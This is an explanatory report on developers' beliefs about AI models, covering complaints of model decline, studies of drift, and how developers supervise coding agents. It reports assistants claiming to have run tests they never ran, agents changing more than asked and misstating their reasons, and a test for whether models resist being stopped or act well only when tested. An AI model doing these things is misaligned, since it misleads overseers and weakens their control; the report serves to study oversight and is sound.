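No published study appears to have compared developers' stated beliefs about named models with measurements of those models. Wu and colleagues asked how developers choose a model, but not whether the choices were right. Copilot Arena and Arena Mode recorded which output people preferred but did not collect any predictions beforehand.

A study that tested these beliefs would first ask developers for testable predictions, such as "On bug fixes in my project, Claude will succeed more often than GPT", and how sure they were of each. It would then run both models several times on tasks from each developer's own project, in the same harness and with comparable settings. Tests would check whether the code worked, and reviewers who did not know which model had written it would judge whether it was easy to read and change. Repeating the runs in a second harness would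 show which differences came from the models rather than the harness.

The score should reflect confidence as well as accuracy, so developers who said they were 90 per cent sure should be right about nine times in ten. Researchers would also need to compare developers' answers with simple rules, such as always choosing the newest model or the one with the highest benchmark score. If developers did no better than these rules, their experience would be adding little. Researchers would also have to let developers answer that there was no difference, since that would be the right answer when two models performed almost equally.

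Researchers could then use the same outputs to test whether a model's name affects how developers rate its code. Some developers would see the correct name on each piece of code, some a false name, and some no name. If ratings followed the name shown, this would show that reputation influences them. The developers who saw no name would also guess which model wrote each piece, to show whether they can recognise a model from its code.

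New models arrive so often that the particular rankings would soon be out of date. But each release would also give the researchers a chance to test whether developers' beliefs become more accurate with use. They could ask the same developers for predictions a week after a release and again three months later.

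## Complaints that a model has got worse

Many developers compare a model with how they remember it and conclude that it has got worse. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), almost every widely used language model has drawn complaints that it "got dumber". Such a complaint has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

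| Explanation | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed | The company moves its product to a new snapshot | Give the old and new snapshots the same tasks |
| The harness or settings changed | The company lowers the default amount of reasoning | Run the same snapshot with the old harness and settings |
| The tasks got harder | A developer's project has grown from 500 lines of code to 50,000 | Repeat tasks saved from before the decline |
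| The user's standard rose | A developer who used to be pleased with a rough draft now expects a finished program | Have the user rate old answers again without knowing their age |
| Chance | The agent happens to fail three times in one afternoon | Collect more results |

Most of these tests need things users seldom have, such as an old version of the harness or a record of earlier answers. Users therefore rely on folk theories, some quite technical. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of user-reported risks, has a category for degradation caused by quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that the model costs less to run.

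### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known early evidence of real change comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The study compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, answered the same questions. GPT-4 changed a great deal in those three months, though not always for the worse.

| What the researchers measured in GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
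|---|---|---|
| Correctly saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that passed their tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed once the researchers removed any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Correct answers to questions that required several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Correct answers on a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion-survey questions it was willing to answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |

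The two rows about programs show how GPT-4 could get both better and worse at the same task. The June snapshot put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for only the code, so a harness that ran the output directly would have failed nearly every time. Someone reading the answer in a chat window would have seen neatly formatted code that was correct more often than before.

The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that the first version of the paper had tested only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March snapshot called almost everything prime and the June snapshot called almost everything composite, so neither could really do the task. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composites of their own, and the March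 snapshot still scored 84 per cent. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, and nearly all composites in the range have one. The March snapshot could evidently recognise easy composites, such as even numbers, and the June one no longer worked through the problem. Its average answer was four characters long, down from 638, even though the prompt asked it to think step by step.

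Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its behaviour, or what it does. Companies regularly adjust models with fine-tuning, a cheaper stage of training that follows the main one, and this can change a model's behaviour without removing its capabilities. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost a capability. But they acknowledge that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a lost capability, because a prompt that used to work may stop working.

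Some of the differences between two runs are always due to chance, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured how much for the opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27 per cent of its answers between March and June. When they ran the same snapshot twice, it changed 2.8 per cent in one case and 7.0 per cent in the other. The change between versions was much larger than chance would explain.

OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that after an update "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports. Companies still update models without changing their names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that researchers ran twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour was reversed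 in the second run.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Other people thought the users had changed. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in July 2023 that users were probably noticing more of GPT-4's flaws because the novelty had worn off (Willison, 2023). This idea was hard to test because people would have to judge the same model repeatedly over a long period without knowing which model it was.

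Chen, Zheng and Zhu realised that the website Chatbot Arena had already collected such judgments. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. The researchers took the public record of votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept those in which neither model could have changed, because each was either a dated snapshot or a model whose trained network anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

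They describe the decision to reject both answers with a simple rule. A voter does so when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

where q_a and q_b are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. Suppose a voter thinks that two answers deserve 6 and 4 out of 10, and accepts anything worth at least 5. They will vote for the first answer. If their threshold later rises to 7, they will reject both, although they still think the first is better. They will also reject both if the threshold stays at 5 but they read more carefully, find a mistake in the first answer, and lower its mark to 4.5.

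Chen, Zheng and Zhu count voters as pickier whether they have raised their standards or started reading more closely, since votes alone don't show which happened. Votes can also become harsher because the answers really are worse, for example when the question is harder. The researchers had to rule this out before attributing harsher votes to the voters.

To measure the trend, they compared each pair of models only with itself at other times:

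share of "both are bad" = α_p + β × months since May 2023

α_p is a separate starting level for each pair p, so a weak pair can have a high share of rejections throughout without affecting the trend. The monthly change, β, was 1.71 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.18. For comparison, "both are bad" made up 17.1 per cent of all the votes in the analysis.

Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. Most pairs were on the site for much less time, and half of the votes were on pairs that lasted about two months or less, so the researchers had to estimate the long-term trend from many short, overlapping comparisons. On the few pairs that voters judged over six months or more, the rise was smaller, at 1.10 points a month.

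Meanwhile, the models on the site got much better. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet across all votes on the site, including those on models that could change, users chose "both are bad" 19.4 per cent of the time in the first month and 20.6 per cent in the last.

### A stable ranking and stricter voters

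Voters became more likely to reject both answers, but when they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often as before. In 2024, when 92 per cent of the votes were cast, the share rejecting both answers rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the estimated trend in the stronger model's share was 0.00 points a month, and the data are consistent with a total change of at most about two points in either direction between January and August.

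The stable ranking is evidence against some of the alternatives. If one model in a pair had secretly got worse, it would have started losing to the other more often, and if voters had become careless, the stronger model's share would have drifted towards half. However, the ranking might also have stayed stable if the questions had become harder for both models. It was less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, although there were few votes in those months. The ranking is also stable only as an average over many pairs, which does not mean that first place on the leaderboard is secure. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes can be enough to change the top model.

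Chen, Zheng and Zhu found signs that votes got harsher both because the same people became stricter and because stricter people joined the site. Among 24,508 voters with votes at least a month apart, each voter's rejections rose by an average of 1.90 points a month. A smaller group had voted on the same pair of models more than a month apart, and their rejections of that pair rose by 2.30 points a month, though with much more uncertainty. Later newcomers were also stricter from the start, with the chance that a person's first vote was "both are bad" rising by 1.25 points for each month later that they joined the voting.

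Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher on the next pair. The researchers could test this because the site, not the voters, chose which models appeared. If better models raise people's standards, they seem to do it gradually.

### Correcting ratings with unchanged models

Of the 18 unchanged models with the most data, 17 showed a significant rise in how often users rejected their answers, which averaged 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked only one of these models could easily conclude that it was getting worse.

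Chen, Zheng and Zhu corrected for this by using the other models as a reference. Suppose that rejections of pairs containing model X rise by eight points between January and June, while rejections of unchanged pairs without X rise by seven. Seven of X's eight points are then part of a general trend, and only one might be specific to X. After this correction, the average rise across all 18 models was 0.19 points a month, down from 1.40. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

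The correction removes whatever affects all the models, so a company can use it without knowing whether stricter users or harder questions caused a decline. The company would have to keep some old snapshots running and include them in blind comparisons. The study did not show how well the method detects a real regression, because none of the 18 models had one as far as the researchers knew. Researchers could test this by deliberately weakening a model and checking whether its decline remained after the correction.

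### Whether the voters or the questions changed

The study's main weakness is that the public record does not include the prompts. People who have used chatbots for a year may ask harder questions than they did at first, so a model may fail more often even if their standards have not risen. The study did have each prompt's language and length, and a language model's labels for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. Adjusting for these reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts without a follow-up, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

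These labels are crude. Two requests to fix a program can both be labelled complex even if one concerns 50 lines of code and the other 5,000. Together, the recorded features explained only 2 per cent of the variation in votes on a given pair. The researchers calculate that the rise would disappear if a complete description of the prompts explained 23 per cent, under a standard assumption about how the missing features relate to the recorded ones. It is unclear whether a complete description would explain that much. The most direct check is to look at prompts that many people sent. The rise among these was similar, at 1.61 points a month, but there were too few votes for it to be statistically significant.

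An unchanged model can also become less useful because the world has changed. Someone who asks a model from early 2023 to recommend a new phone will get a reasonable answer in 2023 and an outdated one in 2024. A voter could reject the later answer without having become stricter. The study did not test for this.

The record also distinguishes voters only by a coded version of their network address. Several people in an office may share an address, and one person may vote from both home and work. If stricter newcomers gradually replaced earlier voters at a shared address, the record would show a single voter becoming stricter. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the rise at the same address was larger than the difference between earlier and later newcomers. Uncertainty about who voted also matters less than the missing prompts, because people would still be judging the models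 more harshly, even if they were different people.

The company running a model could also have changed its settings without changing the snapshot. The researchers checked the length of the answers for signs of this. Only eight of the 40 models they checked passed their strict test for stable length, but rejections rose by 1.16 points a month on pairs of those eight too.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that people came to judge unchanged models more harshly, and somewhat weaker evidence that rising standards were the reason. It cannot show that any particular complaint is mistaken. It left out 23 models that might have changed, including consumer products, which many people complain about.

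The data also end in August 2024 and come from chat. A developer who leaves an agent to work for an hour may judge it differently from someone comparing two short answers. The site, now called Arena, has kept collecting votes and has more than 5.5 million on text answers, according to a summary of a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026). Researchers could use the later votes to find out whether people are still becoming harsher.

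### How many tasks it takes to notice a decline

A user who wants to know whether an agent has got worse needs enough tasks to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. The approximate number needed in each period, before and after the suspected change, is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after. The other two numbers depend on how sure the user wants to be. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. They add up to 2.8.

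Suppose an update lowers an agent's success rate from 60 to 57 per cent:

n = 2.8² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43] / 0.03² = 7.84 × 0.4851 / 0.0009 ≈ 4,200

To detect a small decline, a developer who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would need about 210 working days before the update and another 210 after it. By then, the company would probably have released several more updates. Larger declines are much easier to detect, because doubling the difference cuts the number of tasks needed to roughly a quarter.

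| Success rate before | Success rate after | Tasks needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | about 4,200 |
| 60% | 50% | about 380 |
| 60% | 40% | about 90 |
| 60% | 30% | about 40 |

A company has far more data than any one user. If its customers gave the agent 100,000 tasks a day, it would have 4,200 results in about an hour. A three-point fall in the success rate would also matter to the company, because 3,000 more tasks would fail each day. But the company would need a reliable way to tell which tasks had failed, and many customers close the window on a useless answer without reporting it.

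Large numbers of users also guarantee some convincing false alarms. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time will fail five tasks in a row about 1 per cent of the time. If 100,000 people each give it five tasks today, about 1,000 of them will see it fail every time, even though the agent hasn't changed. A few dozen posts from these users are enough to make others suspect an update.

A user can notice a rare but severe fault much sooner if it almost never happened before. Suppose an agent used to delete files without permission once in 100,000 tasks, and a faulty update makes it do so once in 100. A user then has an 80 per cent chance of seeing a deletion within about 160 tasks, compared with less than 0.2 per cent without the fault. A single deletion is therefore good evidence that something has changed, whereas a single failure to fix a bug is hardly any evidence.

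A rare failure, however, is strong evidence of a fault only if the fault makes it much more likely. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 replies from each version of a model. The deleted file is informative because the fault makes it 1,000 times more likely. But it is much less informative when the person reporting it is one of 100,000 users, because a one-in-100,000 accident will then happen to somebody nearly every day. A company therefore has to check whether it is receiving more of these reports than usual.

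### How opinion shifts after a release

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) found that complaints become more common after some releases. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* covers 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to identify which AI models each post mentioned, whether it was positive, neutral or negative about them, and what themes it raised. They then compared posts from before and after each release, over periods ranging from 25 days for DeepSeek to 131 days for xAI.

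The table shows four releases with clear shifts, in percentage points.

| Release | Change in positive posts | Change in negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 |

After the release of GPT-5, the share of posts about declining performance rose by 9.3 percentage points, more than any other theme. Users knew the model had changed because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, which many of them were used to. Some complained of broken writing and coding routines, while others missed GPT-4o as a companion. A user may sincerely call the new model worse for either reason, but only the first is likely to show up in a coding evaluation.

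Posts about declining performance also rose by 6.8 points after Claude 4.1. Part of this increase followed a fault in late August 2025 that Anthropic acknowledged, so at least some of the complaints were right. Others concerned new weekly usage limits, which can make a product less useful without affecting the quality of its answers.

Some users expected a decline before they had seen one. In a post that Rahimzadeh and colleagues paraphrase, a user advised others to save everything they could from the new Claude model, to have proof "when they quietly make it worse in a few weeks". A user who expects a decline may treat any failure as confirmation. But saving old results is still good advice, because it lets users repeat the same tasks later.

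Opinion of a company's models can improve over time. The share of posts about Anthropic's models that were negative fell from 49 to 27 per cent between late 2023 and late 2025, while the share for OpenAI's rose from 27 to 46 per cent between late 2022 and late 2025. If users' standards were rising, Anthropic's products must have improved faster than those standards rose, or people with different needs must have joined the discussion.

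Reddit posts are a poor measure of how common a problem is, because people who post about AI there tend to be more technical than other users and the same person can post many times. The themes are also less reliable than the overall figures for positive and negative posts. The researchers divided the posts into 365 batches and checked each post only for themes that the software had found in that post's batch. A theme could seem to spread partly because the software had found it in more batches.

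### Changes that users would not notice

Some regressions may produce no complaints. A developer who uses a model to fix bugs would never find out if it became more willing to help with a dangerous request, or less willing to let its operator stop it. Kaplan calls such tendencies a model's disposition, and built a test to detect when they drift.

The test has three sets of questions. The first tests whether the model would take more resources or access than a task requires, the second whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and the third whether it refuses harmful requests. Another language model classifies the answers. To measure how much the results vary by chance, Kaplan put the questions to each version of a model twice. On the first set, the difference between the two runs averaged 0.6 percentage points across 40 versions. The difference was statistically significant for two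 versions, about as many as expected by chance.

Kaplan then created drift on purpose by fine-tuning two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice. The share of the advice that was subtly harmful ranged from none to all. The smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 points for the questions about resources and about being stopped, depending on the model and its settings, and about 11 to 23 points for the harmful requests.

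Turning reasoning on could hide nearly all of the drift. Qwen can reason before it answers, and its operator can switch this off. With reasoning off, a version trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful gave good answers to the questions about resources 30 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the difference was 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. A company that tested such a model with reasoning on, and later switched reasoning off to save money, could release a product that behaved much worse than the one it tested, even though the model itself had not changed.

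The test is of limited use for investigating complaints about commercial products. Kaplan tried it on two small models and did not test closed models or their providers' updates. Readings of the same model on different servers also differed by up to about three points, so a small change might come from the server. The questions also look like a test, so a model that recognised them and deliberately behaved well could pass, though Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results.

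## What developers check when they supervise coding agents

Developers seldom have time to check everything a coding agent does. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Developers therefore use their beliefs about an agent to decide what to check. For example, a developer who has seen an agent break login code twice but never page layout might conclude that login code is its weak spot, and so read every login change and skim the rest. They are then more likely to miss errors in the other code, so if their belief is wrong, they may never find out.

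### Which stages of the work developers watch

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervised agents. The researchers used the sessions and diagrams to divide supervision into seven stages:

- **Plan:** the developer defines the task and its limits, often with an agent's help.
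- **Monitor:** the developer follows the agent's reasoning and actions as it works.
- **Wait:** the developer leaves the agent running and does something else.
- **Review:** the developer inspects or tests the finished work.
- **Teach:** the developer tells the agent what to correct.
- **Manual fix:** the developer makes the correction.
- **Update assets:** the developer records lessons for later tasks, such as in an instruction file.

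Waiting is a separate stage because developers often stop watching while an agent works. One participant used the time for "other work" or to "just watch YouTube". A developer who reviews the code afterwards can still catch a bad edit, but may never learn that the agent opened a file of passwords, because opening a file leaves no trace in the code.

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. In a random sample of 30, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review, 204 planning and 73 monitoring. These counts reflect what developers discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time. But records of real sessions also suggest that developers make most corrections after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, but objected to or corrected its work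 after about 46 per cent of prompts.

When developers update the files they keep for an agent, they can turn a belief about the agent into a standing rule. One Reddit user kept a file called MISTAKES.md that listed every mistake the agent made. Such a file can stop the agent from repeating an error, but it may become outdated when the model changes.

### Shortcuts for reviewing finished work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched agents in real time, partly because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. They relied on four shortcuts when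 reviewing the results. The researchers did not observe the developers at work, so the findings are based on what the developers said they checked.

Some developers judged the agent's work by its plan, which they read and then assumed it had followed. "I don't care what it does in between," one explained. This works when the plan is detailed and the agent keeps to it, and correcting a plan takes less effort than rewriting code. But developers who check only the plan miss any departures from it and anything it left out. One of Park and colleagues' participants had found that agents fill such gaps by guessing, and that the guesses became visible only in the finished work. Departures are also common. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent of developers said they stepped in because an agent had changed more than they asked.

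**Treating passing tests as proof.** Other developers reviewed the test results instead of the code. One argued that if people could guarantee good tests, they could treat the code "as a complete black box". But tests can catch only the failures they cover. For example, a function that saves every upload to the same temporary file will pass a test that uploads one file at a time, but may mix up two users' files when they upload at the same time. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can also build the same misunderstanding into both. Assistants also sometimes claim to have run tests they never ran.

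Developers skimmed the list of changed files, the names of new functions, or the agent's summary of its work. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is much less likely to reveal a wrong detail in reasonable-looking code or a missing permission check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Summaries may also be inaccurate. One of the interviewed developers estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 per cent of the time, and sounded confident anyway.

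Some developers trust the agent when they work with unfamiliar languages or libraries. One developer, asked about libraries they had never used, said, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This trust is reasonable if the agent is more competent than the developer in that area, which is plausible for a popular language. But the developer will miss mistakes that only an expert would recognise, even after reading every line.

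Some evidence suggests that agents are harder to use well on unfamiliar tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and uses a model to rate each user's knowledge of the task from the transcripts. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison is indirect because the same transcripts supplied both the ratings and the outcomes. Evidence of success included passing tests and the user's approval, so a session with an unnoticed error could still count as a success.

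### When two agents agree

One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same prompt and said, "If both are showing similar things, I have higher confidence". Agreement between the agents is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two agents each diagnose the same 100 bugs, and each gets 80 right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 bugs, only one is right on 32, and both are wrong on four. If each bug has four equally likely wrong diagnoses, the agents will give the same wrong diagnosis for about one of those four bugs.

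Now suppose the same bugs tend to mislead both agents. Each agent still diagnoses 80 bugs correctly, but both are wrong about 16, and they give the same wrong diagnosis for 12 of those.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents are right | 64 | 76 |
| Both give the same wrong diagnosis | 1 | 12 |
| The agents disagree | 35 | 12 |
| Share of agreed diagnoses that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.6% |
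| First agent's 20 errors that a disagreement reveals | 19 | 8 |

Agreement between agents is strong evidence that a diagnosis is right if their errors are independent, but if their errors are correlated, it only reduces the chance of a mistake from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent. Disagreement is useful either way because it means that at least one agent is wrong.

Different models' errors can be strongly correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions.

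Some developers in the Reddit threads asked models from different companies to review one another's work, which is probably better than using two models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same mistake if they shared a developer or an architecture. But more accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so two leading models may share many of their mistakes. Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the rates may be different for code. Two agents that receive the same prompt can also both repeat a mistake in it.

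### Treating the agent as a junior engineer

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, compared what developers said with what they did. They interviewed 15 professional developers with one to five years of experience about security and AI. Fourteen then did a coding task with Google's Gemini CLI agent while the researchers watched. The developers could add a function for updating user profiles, set up a new project, or fix an upload function that mixed up users' files. The instructions did not mention security.

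In the interviews, developers often described the AI as a junior colleague. One called it "slightly a junior engineer" and said, "I trust him, but not 100%". Developers who thought of it this way were more likely to say they reviewed its work carefully and less likely to say they accepted its suggestions wholesale.

They did not always act on this view in the coding sessions. None of the 14 asked for secure code in their first prompt, according to the paper's main findings, although another passage puts the number at 12. Only two found security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the new profile function took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change someone else's profile. The other finished the task and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent replied that attackers could overload the service, which the developer had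 not considered. The other 12 either did not check for security problems or were satisfied with code that had them.

Developers who think of an agent as a junior engineer have a reason to check its work, but the comparison doesn't help them decide what to check for. It may also lead them to look for the wrong warning signs, such as clumsy mistakes, whereas one participant worried that AI-written code "can look correct but still be insecure". The two successful developers had more specific habits. They checked who had permission to do what and asked about security separately.

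Developers may be more careful at work than in a study. One was satisfied with the agent's code in the session but said he would not have been in his job. However, the participants had just discussed security in an interview, which ought to have reminded them to think about it.

The role developers give to AI varies with their experience. *From Teacher to Colleague* (Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk, 2025) analysed the answers of 3,380 developers to a 2024 survey by the software company JetBrains. Respondents could choose from 13 roles, add their own, or select "None of the above". The table shows how the odds of choosing an answer changed with each additional unit of coding experience. An odds ratio above 1 means more experienced developers were more likely to choose that answer.

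| Answer | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| None of the above | 1.38 |
| Junior colleague | 1.17 |
| Content generator | 1.09 |
| Teacher | 0.88 |

The other roles had no statistically significant relationship with experience. Experience also did not predict how many AI tools a developer had tried, so the difference is not simply that newcomers use more of them.

JetBrains did not ask about checking in its survey, so the results don't show whether developers who see the AI as a teacher check it less than those who see it as a junior colleague, as one might expect. The survey also predates most of today's coding agents. In the sessions that Bappy and colleagues observed, how far into their careers developers were when AI tools arrived did not predict who found the security problems.

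### How approval habits change with experience

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users tend to skip this check more often as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code usage. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

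Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Both trends fit that interpretation, but users interrupt only when they notice something, so interruptions don't measure how many problems they miss. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented. Most commands are safe, so users could approve nearly all of them and still be reading carefully. To test this, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5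 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company published these results to support making that check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But they refused requests less often as a session went on, which suggests they were reading them less carefully.

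In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The earlier figures therefore describe people using a product that normally prompted them for approval before acting. Under the new default, software determines which actions most of these users see before they happen.

Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. Among those who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent said this, which was not a significant difference. A researcher who asked only about code review would therefore get a misleading picture of how closely these developers supervise their agents.

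Reviewers also approve more of agents' finished code as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Over seven months in 2025, their approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of pull requests written by people fell during the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

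The researchers think reviewers had probably got into the habit of approving code. They argue that people with well-founded trust would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely someone reads, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The researchers did not measure whether the agents' code had improved, so they cannot tell whether the growing trust was a mistake.

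### Whether developers check where the errors are

Checking only part of an agent's work can be reasonable. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that developers have to settle for good-enough supervision because agents produce more than anyone can fully inspect. Anthropic similarly argues that users don't need to approve every action if they can intervene when it matters. Both arguments are sound, but selective checking works well only if developers choose the right things to check.

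A developer who is wrong about where an agent makes mistakes can catch fewer errors than one who chooses which changes to read at random. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, 10 of which contain errors. Six of the errors are among 20 changes to login code, one is among 20 changes to page layout, and three are among the other 60. A developer has time to read 20 changes and catches every error in them. If they read the login changes, they catch six errors. If they choose at random, they catch two on average. If they read the layout changes, perhaps because their previous agent was bad at layout, they catch only one.

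The severity of an error matters as well as its frequency. A developer might reasonably spend more time on a rare error that could delete customer data than on a common one that puts a button in the wrong place.

Developers seem to give some weight to these risks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21 per cent often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, while 36 per cent often let them use the internet and other outside services that way. Scrutinising plans is also sensible, since mistakes are easy to correct at that stage.

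Other results suggest that people do not review actions more carefully when the risk is higher. The testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command later in a session, although the command was no safer. Wu and colleagues also found that, for six of seven kinds of action, developers working on safety-critical systems gave approval without close review more often than other developers did. Some of these developers may have had other protections, such as an environment where the agent could do little damage. But the survey found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy used more safeguards.

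How much freedom an agent got depended more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in autonomy, while the type of activity, such as testing or planning, explained 2.1 per cent. If agents were reliably worse at some activities and developers adjusted for it, activity should explain more of the variation. This evidence is weak, though, because agents may struggle with different activities in different projects, and most of the variation was unexplained.

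None of these studies recorded both what developers checked in their daily work and where the agent's errors were. Developers could test their choices by regularly reading a few randomly chosen changes that they would normally skip. If 5 per cent of the skipped changes contained an error that the developer could recognise, reading 20 would give about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, and reading 60 would give about a 95 per cent chance.

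## Why some noticed failures are reported and others are not

A user who notices that a chatbot has invented a source can reword the question, ask again, switch to another product, complain to the company or post a screenshot. Only the last two tell anyone else what happened. The choice depends partly on what the user thinks went wrong.

### How blame directs the complaint

| What the user blames | Likely response | Evidence for the link |
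|---|---|---|
| Their own prompt | Reword it | Interviews with a few developers |
| Chance | Try again | Conjecture |
| The model | Correct it, or check its answer elsewhere | What people said they would do |
| The company | Post in public, or stop using the product | Case studies and interviews |

Some developers blame themselves before they blame the AI. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 76 people do short programming tasks, most of them with AI, and interviewed 14 afterwards. One said of ChatGPT, "If the output is wrong, I must've messed up the prompt." When AI-generated code went wrong, another spent three minutes checking whether their laptop was broken. Some also criticised themselves for relying on AI at all, and one felt guilty for finishing a task without learning anything. Guilt may also discourage developers from reporting failures, since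 a report would reveal how much of the work the AI did, but the researchers did not ask about reporting. They recruited most participants from university courses, so professional developers may be less hard on themselves.

Rewording can also strengthen the belief that the prompt caused the failure. If the second attempt succeeds by luck, the user credits the new wording and sees nothing to report.

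Nobody appears to have tested whether people who blame a failure on chance try again instead of reporting it. This is plausible, because trying again takes seconds and outputs do vary. If people do this, serious faults could go unreported. Suppose a fault randomly ruins one answer in five, and users complain only after three failures in a row. Fewer than one task in 100 would then lead to a complaint.

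### Blaming the model, the company or the user

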